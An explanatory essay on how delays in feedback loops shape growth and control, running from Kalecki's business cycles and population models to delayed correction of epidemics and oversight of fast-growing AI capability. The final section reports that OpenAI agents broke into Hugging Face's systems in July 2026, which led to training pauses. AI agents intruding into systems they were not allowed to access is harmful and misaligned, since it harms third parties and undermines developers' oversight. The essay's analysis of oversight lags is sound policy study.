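A bad harvest decision lasts a year, but a factory can remain in use for decades. In *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles* (1935), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki built a model of business cycles around the time between ordering equipment and receiving it. While firms build the equipment, their spending raises profits and encourages further orders. Once the equipment is in use, it competes with existing equipment and discourages new orders. If J is the deviation of orders from the level needed to replace worn-out equipment, his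 equation has the form

J′(t) = A·J(t) − B·J(t − T)

Kalecki's model of the business cycle combines immediate reinforcement with a late limit, as Hutchinson's equation does. Kalecki took the average lag to be 0.6 years. His figures put the rate of immediate reinforcement, A, at about 1.58 per year and the rate of the delayed limit, B, at about 1.70 per year, which produces a steady ten-year cycle.

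Kalecki's cycle is about 17 times as long as its lag, compared with four or five times in Hutchinson's equation. The immediate reinforcement almost cancels the late limit, so orders change direction slowly. The length of a cycle is therefore a poor guide to the length of the lag that causes it. Kalecki's result is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because he chose the parameters so that the cycle would neither grow nor die away.

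In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), the management scientist John Sterman tested how people behave in such a system. His players ran a simulated beer supply chain with four stages: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Orders took time to travel up the chain, and beer took time to travel down it. Each week, a case in stock cost $0.50 and a case of unfilled orders cost $1. Customers bought four cases a week, then eight from the fifth week on.

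That single change in demand caused large swings. Players ran short and ordered more, then ordered again before the earlier orders arrived. When the beer came, they had far too much. Orders also became more extreme from one stage to the next, and the average team's costs were about ten times the benchmark for good play. Sterman found that players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received.

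The experiment shows that people can create a cycle even when demand is steady. But its players were new to the task, could not see the other stages' stocks, and had no market price to guide them. Firms that make large investments usually have better information, though they may face rivals whose plans they cannot see.

### Computing capacity for AI

Computing capacity for AI shares several features with these models. A data centre needs chips, memory, a building and electricity, each with its own lag, and its owner has to commit money well before the centre can earn anything.

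Suppose demand doubles every year and new capacity takes two years to build. A firm that expects this growth to continue orders enough capacity for four times today's demand. If growth then slows to one doubling every two years, demand has only doubled when the new capacity arrives, and half the capacity is surplus. This glut can arise even if no firm builds more than its original forecast required. The surplus is larger when firms plan for faster growth or when construction takes longer.

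Several firms may also respond to the same shortage without knowing how much the others have ordered. A component shortage can make this worse, because customers who cannot get enough memory, for example, might order more than they need or place the same order with several suppliers. The excess orders could disappear once supplies improve, and by then the manufacturer might have built a factory to meet them.

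There are also good reasons why a glut might be brief or not occur. In the example, demand would catch up after two more years at the slower growth rate. A fall in price would also help absorb the surplus. If halving the price of computing doubles its use, all the extra capacity can be sold at half the expected price. If use varies with the inverse square of price, so that halving the price quadruples use, a price cut of about 29 percent is enough. Firms can also build in stages and delay later ones if demand weakens, and old chips may wear out or become too expensive to run.

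Lower prices for capacity could still ruin a firm that had borrowed expecting higher ones. Firms could therefore have overbuilt even if their data centres were full.

A glut would lead to a cycle only if firms responded by cutting orders so far that a new shortage followed some years later. Scarce electricity would limit the surplus by slowing construction, but it would also lengthen the lag and make demand harder to forecast, which could enlarge the surplus.

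Spending figures alone don't show whether an expansion will last or is the start of a boom and bust, because firms spend money on construction before anyone knows what demand will be when it is finished. It would be more useful to compare the capacity already on order with the demand expected when it arrives, and to know how much of that demand depends on present prices and how many of the orders firms could still cancel.

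## How a lag can make growth stall

A reinforcing loop whose return per cycle exceeds 1 keeps growing however long its lag is, as the machine-building workshops did, provided that every order eventually arrives and nothing forces the loop to stop. A long enough lag can stop growth if orders can spoil on the way or if money runs out before they arrive.

### Losses during the lag

Suppose value decays at a rate d while it is on its way round the loop. After a lag of T, a share e^(−dT) is left, so the effective return per cycle is R·e^(−dT). Growth requires this to exceed 1, which means

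T < (ln R)/d

With R at 1.5 and d at 0.3 per year, the limit is about 1.35 years. The table shows what happens above and below this limit.

| Lag (years) | Share that survives the lag | Effective return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 1.29 | doubles every 1.4 years |
| 1 | 74% | 1.11 | doubles every 6.6 years |
| 1.35 | 67% | 1.00 | stays level |
| 2 | 55% | 0.82 | halves every 7.1 years |

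Without losses, the loop with the two-year lag would double every 3.4 years.

Decay continues whether or not the quantity is growing, so the factor e^(−dT) stays below 1 even as growth slows, and it can bring growth to a halt. The similar factor e^(−rT) in the earlier growth equations returns to 1 as growth slows.

The limit depends on the logarithm of R, so doubling the return always adds the same amount to it, 2.3 years in this example. Halving the decay rate doubles the limit. Variation in the lags also raises the limit, because early arrivals have had little time to decay. If the lags are exponentially distributed, growth continues up to a mean lag of (R − 1)/d, or 1.67 years.

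Biologists meet this problem in animals that take several seasons to mature, since many die before they can breed. Greyson-Gaito, Streipert and Wolkowicz (2025), in *Adding a fecundity-survival trade-off to a discrete population model with maturation delay*, study equations that in their simplest form amount to

Nₙ₊₁ = s·Nₙ + g·q^T·Nₙ₊₁₋T

Here N is the number of adults, s the share of them that survive a season, g the number of offspring per adult per season, q the share of juveniles that survive each season, and T the number of seasons they need to mature. Crowding lowers s. Suppose that s is 0.75 in an uncrowded population, so an adult lives four seasons on average, and that g is 1, so it has four offspring on average. If q is 0.6, then 1.44 of those offspring reach maturity when it takes two seasons, but only 0.86 when it takes three. Greyson-Gaito and colleagues prove that a population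 whose adults each leave fewer than one mature offspring, like the one that takes three seasons, dies out from any starting size.

The Aldabra giant tortoise takes about 25 years to mature, although earlier models of this kind implied that natural selection should favour the earliest possible maturity. Greyson-Gaito and colleagues therefore add a benefit to maturing late, based on fish, in which late-maturing species tend to be larger and lay more eggs. Suppose the adults in the example have 0.25, 1, 1.5 or 1.7 offspring a season if they mature after one, two, three or four seasons. Their lifetime returns are then 0.6, 1.44, 1.30 and 0.88, so the population survives only if maturity takes two or three seasons. In the full model, the population also goes extinct at both very short and very long delays.

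Several things can decay in a technological loop. Chips lose part of their useful life if they sit in a warehouse until a data centre has power. A sponsor may withdraw funding from a project before anyone can use its results. The results can also lose relevance, for example if engineers tuned a method for software that has since been replaced. If relevance halves every year, a loop with R = 1.5 keeps growing only if its lag is shorter than seven months. But a longer cycle may produce a better result, as it does in the fish, so the shortest cycle is not always the best.

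Whether decay can stall growth also depends on its cause. If results go out of date only because the loop itself is making progress, d is proportional to the growth rate r and falls to zero when growth stops, so this decay slows the loop but can't halt it. Ageing equipment, impatient sponsors and progress by rivals can halt it, because they cause decay even when the loop isn't growing.

### A limited window

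A research programme with five years of funding and a two-year cycle completes only two cycles, because the third would end in year six. If each cycle multiplies the programme's output by 1.5, output grows 2.25-fold in total, regardless of how much it might have grown over fifty years.

Loops with the same long-run growth rate can therefore grow by very different amounts over the same period. A loop with a six-month cycle and a return of about 1.11 has the same long-run rate as this programme, but it completes ten cycles in five years and grows 2.76-fold. A loop with a six-year cycle and a return of 3.4 also has that rate, but it delivers nothing before the money runs out. A small change in cycle time can have a large effect, but only if it changes the number of cycles completed. Cutting the programme's two-year cycle to 21 months still leaves time for only two cycles, while cutting it to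 20 months allows a third.

Nobody may know when the window will close. Suppose many programmes each have a two-year cycle, a return of 1.5 and a constant risk of closure of 0.3 per year. The chance of surviving a cycle is 55 percent, the same as the surviving share in the table. After three cycles, each programme still running has grown about 3.4-fold. But only 17 percent of the programmes are left, and their combined output is 56 percent of what all the programmes produced at the start. Someone who studied only the survivors would wrongly conclude that the loop was growing well.

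### Flat stretches between steps

A loop can also look as if it has stalled when it is only between steps. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, model a population that changes the carrying capacity of its own environment after a lag:

x′(t) = x(t)·(1 − x(t)/(A + B·x(t − T)))

The denominator is the capacity. A is the capacity that nature provides, and B is the capacity that each past member of the population has added, or destroyed if B is negative. The unit of time is how long an uncrowded population takes to grow by a factor of e. Crowding affects growth immediately in this equation and only the change in capacity is delayed, whereas in Hutchinson's equation the effect of crowding is delayed.

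With A = 2, B = 1, a lag of 20 and x at 1 throughout the history, the capacity is 3 until time 20. The population comes within 1 percent of it after about five units of time and then barely changes for another fifteen. Then the capacity that the larger population created begins to take effect, and x climbs to about 5, then 7, and so on, with each flat stretch lasting most of a lag.

Yukalov and colleagues worked out which parameters produce which behaviour. All but the last two rows of the table are for positive A and positive starting capacity.

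| Effect on capacity | Lag | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| B at least 1 | any | grows in steps without limit |
| B from 0 to below 1 | any | moves in steps to A/(1 − B) |
| B from −1 to below 0 | any | alternates above and below A/(1 − B), then settles |
| B below −1 | shorter than T₀ | oscillates and settles |
| B below −1 | exactly T₀ | oscillates forever |
| B below −1 | longer than T₀ | swings grow until the population dies out |
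| B below 0, starting capacity negative | short | grows exponentially |
| B below 0, starting capacity negative | longer | grows to infinity at a finite date |

The critical lag T₀ is arccos(1/B)/√(B² − 1), which is about 5.9 when B is −1.1. With B = −1.25, A = 3 and a lag of 20, a population that starts at 1 dies out at about time 150, after several large swings.

When the capacity is negative, the crowding term changes sign and reinforces growth. Growth can then be singular, meaning that x becomes infinite in a finite time. If A is 2, B is −1.5 and x starts at 2, this happens at time 0.41 when the lag is longer than 0.41, and at time 0.51 when the lag is 0.3. When the lag is below about 0.27, x grows only exponentially. Yukalov and colleagues concede that a negative capacity is difficult to interpret, and suggest that the equation then describes cooperation between the population's members.

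For growth in steps, the lag changes the speed of growth but not the condition that B is at least 1. With B = 2, x eventually grows at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time without a lag and about 0.033 with a lag of 20.

During the first flat stretch, an observer cannot tell whether growth will continue without limit or level off. When the lag is long, each jump is about B times as large as the one before. With A = 2 and a start at 1, the first three jumps are 3, 6 and 12 if B is 2, and 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 if B is 0.5. An observer needs two jumps to estimate B, and so must wait at least one full lag after the first.

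The model is stronger evidence that a lag can produce staircase growth than that lags cause the staircases seen in real data. Yukalov and colleagues point to the growth of the world's urban population and of energy use, but they compare only the shapes of the curves and leave quantitative tests for later. Wars, recessions or a series of unrelated inventions could also produce steps. According to *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023), which returns to the model, staircase growth is typical only when births outnumber deaths and competition outweighs cooperation.

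### The long wait for electric factories

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the mid-1880s, but around 1900 steam engines still provided about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machines, according to Devine (1983). Motors reached about 78 percent in 1929. Productivity took just as long to rise. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that output in American manufacturing, relative to inputs of capital and labour, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used this history to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

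In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a system of shafts and belts that ran every machine. Many firms at first used electric motors to turn the same shafts and changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Firms could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the rest. These changes usually required a new factory, and replacing an old one did not pay while it was still serviceable. Cheap power from central stations also arrived late, mostly after 1914.

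The delay therefore depended on how long old factories lasted, what electricity cost and how willing firms were to invest, and was not a fixed property of the electric motor. Electrification was also not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which led firms to hire and manage workers differently. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other. They find that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, and that capital became more productive where electrification went further. This is good evidence that a technology's gains can arrive decades late, but not that the motors were part of a self-reinforcing loop.

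### Investment that the accounts leave out

Some flat periods may be partly a measurement error. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) points out that a firm adopting a major technology must also train staff and redesign its work, and that national accounts record little of this as investment. If a firm moves 10 of its 100 workers from production to redesigning its processes, measured output falls by 10 percent, although the redesign is useful output too. When those workers return and the new processes raise output to 10 percent above its original level, productivity seems to have jumped without any investment. Productivity growth is therefore understated at first and overstated later, which gives the curve its J shape. The error disappears once investment and the stock of past investment settle into steady growth.

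Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If investors value a firm at more than the cost of its computers and other recorded assets, part of the excess may reflect trained staff and better processes. On this basis, the researchers estimate that American productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above at the end of 2017. But the method depends on share prices being right, and it will overstate the hidden assets if investors expect too much of a new technology.

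Some of the early losses are real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, before generative AI was widespread. A one standard deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower productivity. A statistical method meant to isolate the causal effect gave a loss of about 44 percent, but only for businesses whose adoption depended on having AI expertise. AI users also held more unfinished stock and cut staff, which suggests disruption on the factory floor. Early adopters grew faster on average over the following years, but only "conditional on survival". As with the research programmes, leaving out the failures makes the later gains look larger.

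### Late gains or no gains

A technology that will never deliver gains also produces a flat line. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves list unfounded hopes for technology as a rival explanation for slow productivity growth. The dispute continues over AI. Brynjolfsson thinks the gains have begun to arrive, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, attribute the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly to older causes.

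A period without gains should lower confidence in a technology by an amount that depends on the distribution of the lag. Suppose a technology has an even chance of working and, if it works, its gains arrive after an exponentially distributed wait that averages ten years. The chance that it works falls to 27 percent after ten years without gains and 12 percent after twenty. If no gains could arrive in under twenty years, however, the first ten years without them would be no evidence either way. Supporters of a failing project can keep using this argument by extending the minimum lag, unless they committed themselves to a figure at the start.

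Looking at the intermediate stages can help distinguish a delay from a failure. Electric motors' share of factory power rose throughout the years when productivity was nearly flat, which would have been unlikely if the technology had failed. But someone counting motors in 1910 could still have misjudged when productivity would rise, because many of the motors were turning the old shafts.

### Stalls that need no lag

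Growth can also slow without a lag, either because each further gain is harder to achieve or because the quantity is near a ceiling. In the lag-free power law, each doubling takes longer than the last whenever the returns exponent is below 1. An ordinary logistic curve, in which crowding acts at once on a fixed capacity, levels off completely. The ceiling A/(1 − B) in Yukalov's model also does not depend on the lag T, which determines only how long each step towards the ceiling takes.

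A shorter lag would have a different effect for each cause of stalling, which helps tell them apart. It would restart growth in a loop that loses too much during the lag, fit more cycles into a limited period, and shorten the flat stretches between steps. If growth has a ceiling, a shorter lag would only make the loop reach it sooner.

Diminishing returns and losses in transit can also combine to stall growth. If R falls as a loop uses up its easiest improvements, the lag at which growth stops gets shorter. With d at 0.3 per year, growth stops at a lag of 3.7 years when R is 3, but at only about four months when R is 1.1. A loop with a one-year lag would stop growing when R fell to 1.35, even though each unit sent round it would return 1.35 units if nothing were lost on the way.

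## How late correction limits control of a growing process

Corrections meant to limit self-reinforcing growth also arrive late. The reservoir with the slow canal could settle however long the lag was, if its gate acted gently enough. A self-reinforcing quantity is harder to control because a correction that is too gentle never overtakes the growth.

### The limit for a simple correction

Suppose a fish farmer grows algae in a tank and wants to keep them at a fixed level. Left alone, they double every ten days. Each day the farmer removes enough to cancel growth at the target level, plus a share k of any excess shown by a test T days earlier. If the test shows a shortage, the farmer removes less than usual. If x is the excess over the target, then

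x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

Without correction, the excess grows at a rate a of 0.069 per day, doubling every 10 days. If the correction rate k is smaller than a, the excess keeps growing. With a lag of seven days, removing 5 percent of the excess per day only lengthens the doubling time to about 24 days.

To find where a correction becomes too strong, try a steady swing, x = cos(ωt), as with the reservoir. The equation holds at every moment only if

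k·cos(ωT) = a and k·sin(ωT) = ω

Dividing the second condition by the first gives tan(ωT) = ω/a, which we can rewrite as

aT = ωT/tan(ωT)

An angle between 0 and π/2 is smaller than its tangent, so the right side is below 1 in that range. If aT is also below 1, the equation has exactly one solution there, and swings die away as long as k lies between a and a/cos(ωT). As aT approaches 1, ωT approaches 0 and a/cos(ωT) approaches a, so the workable range of k shrinks to zero.

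| Lag (days) | Weakest correction that works (share of excess per day) | Strongest correction that works |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.9% | 48% |
| 7 | 6.9% | 18% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| 13 | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| 14 | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| 14.4 or more | none | none |

With a lag of seven days, removing 10 percent per day halves the excess about every 12 days. Removing 25 percent per day causes swings that last about 32 days, each 2.7 times as large as the one before.

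Correction can control the growth only if the lag T is shorter than 1/a, or about 1.44 doubling times, where a is the uncorrected growth rate. Suppose the excess is growing at a small rate r. The test result is then too low by a fraction of about rT, so a correction of strength k falls short by about k·rT. Since k must be at least a to offset the growth, the shortfall is at least a·rT. When aT is above 1, this is more than r, so even slight growth weakens the correction enough to cause faster growth. A much stronger correction would prevent this steady climb but cause growing swings instead.

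### What better controllers gain

The farmer could also respond to how fast the excess was changing, by removing a further h kilograms a day for each kilogram a day by which it was growing. This adds about h·r to the correction, so the limit rises from aT = 1 to aT = 1 + h. But h has to stay below 1. Any sudden change in the growth rate causes an opposite change h times as large one lag later, which causes another in turn, and if h were 1 or more these changes would never fade. The limit is therefore aT = 2, a lag of about 2.9 doubling times.

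With a lag of 20 days, no correction based on the excess alone would work. But the tank would settle if the farmer removed 7.5 percent of the excess per day and set h at 0.7.

Middleton and Miller (2007) prove in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* that no linear controller with fixed rules can exceed this limit if it must cope with every lag from zero upwards. They also describe a controller that comes as close to the limit as desired, but warn that it is not meant for practical use. According to earlier work they cite, controllers whose rules vary periodically can exceed the limit. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018) explain in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* that the exact limit is generally unknown for more complicated processes.

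If the farmer knows the lag, he can also predict the present excess by taking the last test result, calculating how much the algae have grown since, and allowing for what he has removed. With perfect measurements and an exactly known growth rate, this removes the limit. But the calculation multiplies both the measured excess and any error in it by e^(aT). If the test was wrong by 1 kilogram, the prediction is wrong by 4 kilograms after 20 days and by 64 after 60.

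More sophisticated linear controllers cannot avoid this problem. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that noise at some frequency is always amplified by a factor of at least e^(aT), which is how much the process grows during the lag. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) gives the same minimum for outside disturbances. The minimum is 2 for a lag of one doubling time and 8 for a lag of three.

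*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) explains a related trade-off, in which feedback that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Stein compares a control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never gets rid of it. In an unstable system, the amplification outweighs the reduction, and the difference increases with the growth rate.

Stein saw these effects on the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, any deviation in its pitch would have doubled about every 0.12 seconds without computer control. Several design teams looked for a controller that met the usual military safety margins, until a short calculation showed that none existed for the aircraft's hardware. The X-29 flew under an exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident. Control is therefore still possible below the recommended margin, but with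 less room for error.

### Balancing a stick

An upright stick is unstable. The algae equation does not describe it exactly, because the stick has momentum as it tilts, but without correction the tilt soon grows as e^(pt). If the mass is concentrated at the top, p is √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the stick's length. A shorter stick falls faster, so it is harder to balance.

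Leong and Doyle give 0.3 seconds as a typical delay between seeing the stick move and correcting it. The table shows the results of their formula for sticks of different lengths when a person watches the top of the stick.

| Stick length | Time for tilt to double (seconds) | Minimum noise amplification with a 0.3-second delay | Minimum noise amplification with a 0.2-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
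| 2 m | 0.31 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 m | 0.22 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 50 cm | 0.16 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 25 cm | 0.11 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Stein assumes that people can respond to movements of up to about two cycles per second, and finds that a stick becomes much harder to balance when it is shorter than about 45 centimetres. Åström instead recommends keeping the delay below about half a doubling time (0.33/p, where p is the growth rate). With a neural lag of 0.07 seconds, this gives a similar minimum length of about half a metre. A camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance a stick as short as four centimetres.

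These lengths are similar, but they are based on different estimates of the delay. If the delay were 0.3 seconds, Åström's rule would require a stick more than eight metres long, yet many people can balance a broomstick. His rule describes control with a comfortable margin, and people can manage with a smaller one.

A poor choice of measurement can do more harm than a longer delay. If someone balancing a one-metre stick could see only its midpoint, the minimum amplification given by Leong and Doyle's formula would rise from 2.6 to about 15, the same as for a 12-centimetre stick watched at the top.

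### Corrections with a maximum strength

The formulas so far assume that a correction can be as large as necessary. Suppose instead that the farmer can remove at most 7 kilograms a day beyond the usual amount. Once the excess passes about 100 kilograms, the algae grow faster than he can remove them. With a lag of ten days, the excess doubles between the test and the response, so he must respond to a test taken before the excess reaches about 50 kilograms. Stein emphasises that any unstable system with a limited correction has a threshold beyond which the correction can't bring it back.

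Stein gives the 1986 Chernobyl accident as an example, in what he calls a simplified account. At low power, steam in the reactor's cooling water strengthened the chain reaction, which produced more steam. Stein estimates that power doubled about every 0.4 seconds at the end, roughly as fast as a three-metre broomstick falls. A person can balance a broomstick of that length, but the control rods moved too slowly and had too little effect to control the reaction. The operators had also disabled automatic shutdown circuits that, in Stein's view, could have saved the reactor even at a late stage.

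### Controlling an epidemic

Governments faced a similar problem in early 2020, when COVID-19 cases were doubling every few days. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, fitted a simple model to four outbreaks. People usually took a test only after serious symptoms appeared, and laboratories needed more time to report the result. The table gives Casella's estimates of the resulting lag and of the doubling time just before lockdown took effect, when growth had already slowed somewhat.

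| Country | Lag in reported cases (days) | Doubling time (days) | Lag in doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| UK | 10 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| France | 12 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| China | 12 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Governments needed another two to four days to decide and act. The UK issued voluntary advice on 16 March, and its effect appeared in reported cases about ten days later. By then, a full lockdown was coming into force.

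All four lags are longer than 1.44 doubling times. An epidemic does not follow the algae equation exactly, because infected people take time to become infectious, but Casella is also pessimistic about gradual control. He uses a stricter rule from Åström's *Limitations on Control System Performance* (2000), under which the lag should be below 0.225 doubling times for control to tolerate errors in the model. Under this rule, gradual adjustment would be feasible in the outbreaks he studied only if each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others. Halving the lag would raise this limit to 1.2.

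*Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) finds that even when an epidemic is close to steady, regulating the infection rate becomes unstable if the feedback delay is too long compared with the time people stay infectious.

A sufficiently strong lockdown is less sensitive to the lag because it only has to bring the number of new infections per infected person below 1 and keep it there, which does not take fine adjustment. But it must start early, because active cases can keep rising after it begins. Casella calculates that active reported cases peaked at about eight times their level at lockdown in Italy and ten times in France. If hospitals could cope with 80,000 active cases and the same eightfold rise followed, lockdown would have to begin before active cases exceeded 10,000.

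Better measurement can shorten the lag. *Using random testing to manage a safe exit from the COVID-19 lockdown* (2020) proposes testing random members of the public every day, instead of waiting for people to fall ill and seek a test. This would measure the epidemic's growth rate directly and show the effects of a policy sooner.

Casella concedes that no theorem rules out every possible policy. He analyzes carefully designed linear controllers and treats the analysis as a benchmark for other kinds of policy.

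### Oversight of AI

Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every four months, an assumption the next section examines, and that a regulator wants to hold it at a fixed level. If the regulator adjusts restrictions in proportion to the latest measurement, the lag must be shorter than about 5.8 months. Responding to the rate of change as well would extend the limit to about 11.5 months. Under the stricter rule Casella uses, the lag would have to be less than about 27 days.

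The relevant lag is the total time it takes for someone to detect and report a change, the regulator to decide what to do, developers to comply, and the effect to show up in new measurements. If testing took one month, reporting two, the decision three and compliance two, the lag would be eight months, and capability would quadruple in that time.

New laws can take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. At one doubling every four months, capability would double nearly ten times in that period. But that was the time it took to set up a system of control. A regulator that already has the power to restrict a model might act within weeks, so the full delay applies only if a problem requires powers that nobody has yet.

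A regulator could also halt development, much as governments imposed lockdowns, instead of adjusting it in proportion. The 5.8-month limit would not apply, but the lag would still determine how early the regulator had to act. With an eight-month lag, it would have to order a halt when measured capability was a quarter of the level it wanted to avoid. The halt would also have to cover every important developer and remain enforceable, unlike the shutdown circuits at Chernobyl.

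The farmer can remove excess algae from the tank, but an AI regulator cannot make researchers forget a method or recall every copy of a published model. If AI capability overshoots, it may stay high instead of swinging back. The warning about acting too late is therefore more relevant to AI than the one about growing oscillations.

Some rules can take effect without a measurement. For example, a requirement to test every model before release applies however fast capability grows. Advance planning works less well if it depends on an accurate forecast, because small errors in the plan grow in an unstable system. This is why Casella thinks even a carefully calculated epidemic policy needs continual correction.

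Regulators do not usually try to hold a single measure of capability constant. They may care more about security, misuse or whether safeguards keep up, which need not change at the same rate as capability. They also have to choose what to monitor. Reports of harm, for instance, may arrive months after a model's release and depend on who chooses to report. A regulator that relied on them would have a longer lag than one that tested models before release.

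## How long the loops in AI development take, and when their effects show

The amount of warning a regulator gets depends on both its own lags and those in AI development. Faster research improves a developer's internal models first, then its released models, and the change appears in public measurements last. Developers rarely publish how long each step takes, so most available figures are rough estimates by outsiders.

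### One round of the loop

Developers train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In post-training, developers adapt the model to particular kinds of work, often by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and the behaviour that scores well is strengthened.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks of a way to make pretraining more efficient. The idea goes through five steps before it can help to produce another:

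1. Researchers try it in small training runs, which cost far less than a full one.
2. If it works, they include it in the next large pretraining run.
3. Post-training turns the result into a usable model.
4. Staff test the model's abilities and look for dangerous behaviour.
5. Researchers use the model to write code, run experiments and find new ideas.

The first step is itself a small loop. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, describes much of science as choosing a direction, running experiments and checking whether the results make sense. A team might repeat this loop dozens of times before a large run begins.

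If the experiments take three months, the large training run takes three, post-training and testing take two, and the search for the next good idea takes one, a full round takes nine months. These figures are hypothetical. The round ends when researchers start to benefit from the new model, which can be well before its public release.

Many of the steps overlap. Researchers can test ideas for the next model while the current one trains, and testers can start work on an early version. This lets a company start more rounds in a year, but each idea still has to go through the steps in order. Researchers can't use a model for research until it has learned enough to be useful, and they can't be sure how a method performs at full scale before a full-scale run. An idea that arrives just after a large run starts usually has to wait for the next one. If runs start every three months and ideas arrive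 at random, the average wait is a month and a half.

Speeding up one step also moves the delay to another. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model now writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the steps left unchanged limit the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose a change to a program takes five days to write and two to review. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the total falls from seven days to 2.5, but it can't fall below two unless review also gets faster.

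### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides AI development into three loops, according to what the AI improves:

- In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the tools around a model.
- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits.
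- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, or fabs, and run them.

The table gives estimates of the main lag in each loop. Most cover a single step, so a full round would take longer.

| What changes | Main lag | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and prompts around a model | seconds, for the shortest loops | Ord, August 2026 |
| Post-training | a day to several months | Forethought, March 2025 |
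| Pretraining | about 3 months | Forethought, March 2025 |
| Chip design | weeks to start production, about a year to match the existing stock | Forethought, March 2025 |
| Manufacturing technology in existing fabs | many months | Forethought, March 2025 |
| Number of fabs | years | Forethought, March 2025 |
| A successor to today's most advanced lithography | decades | Ord, August 2026 |

The figure of a year for a new chip design comes from Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months. If the number of chips doubles at the same rate, a new design that goes into production today will make up about 16 percent of all chips after three months and half after a year. If each new chip is twice as fast as an old one, total computing power will be only 16 percent higher after three months than it would have been with the old design, and 50 percent higher after a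 year. A company could benefit sooner by reserving the new chips for its most important training runs.

Lags also vary within each loop. A fab can often start printing a new chip design immediately, but an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until ASML builds the improved machines and a fab installs them. Research on basic materials can take much longer to reach a chip. Forethought doubts that such slow parts will hold back a whole loop, partly because they contribute little to current progress and partly because AI should shorten their lags. The second reason seems weaker for steps where building or testing something physical takes most of the time.

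Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge that people pass on in person. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots. Even if AI automated all three on the same day, software would improve first because its lags are shortest.

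### What shortens a cycle

A method that halves the computing needed to train a model lets a company train it in half the time on the same chips, or train a larger model in the same time as before. Efficiency gains therefore shorten the cycle only if developers use them to finish sooner. Smaller experiments also save time, but a method that works in a small run may fail in a large one.

Improving a model without repeating its pretraining saves more. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that selected techniques of this kind improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) had been growing about tenfold a year, so the techniques were equivalent to roughly 8 to 18 months of ordinary progress. Some take only a day to try. Like Ord, Forethought expects such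 quick changes to bring diminishing returns.

How short the cycles could become is very uncertain. Forethought thinks it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, and points out that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days. It concedes that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and that factories may not be able to make general-purpose chips as quickly. The comparison shows that complex machinery can physically be copied that fast, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone will build a factory that does so.

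### What lengthens a cycle

Safety testing can lengthen every round of development, which slows growth for as long as the testing is required. Suppose a nine-month round multiplies a company's research output by 1.5, so output doubles about every 15 months. Adding a month of testing to each round raises the doubling time to about 17 months. A single one-month pause delays everything after it by at most a month and leaves the later growth rate unchanged.

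In July 2026, agents made by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. A two-week pause is about 5 percent of a nine-month round, but a loop that takes one day would miss fourteen rounds.

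After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would stop other tool-using work with its most capable models, including both training and running them, the Press Trust of India reported. Stopping internal use can slow research more widely than stopping a training run, because researchers lose the help of their best models. Delaying a release need not slow research if staff can still use the model.

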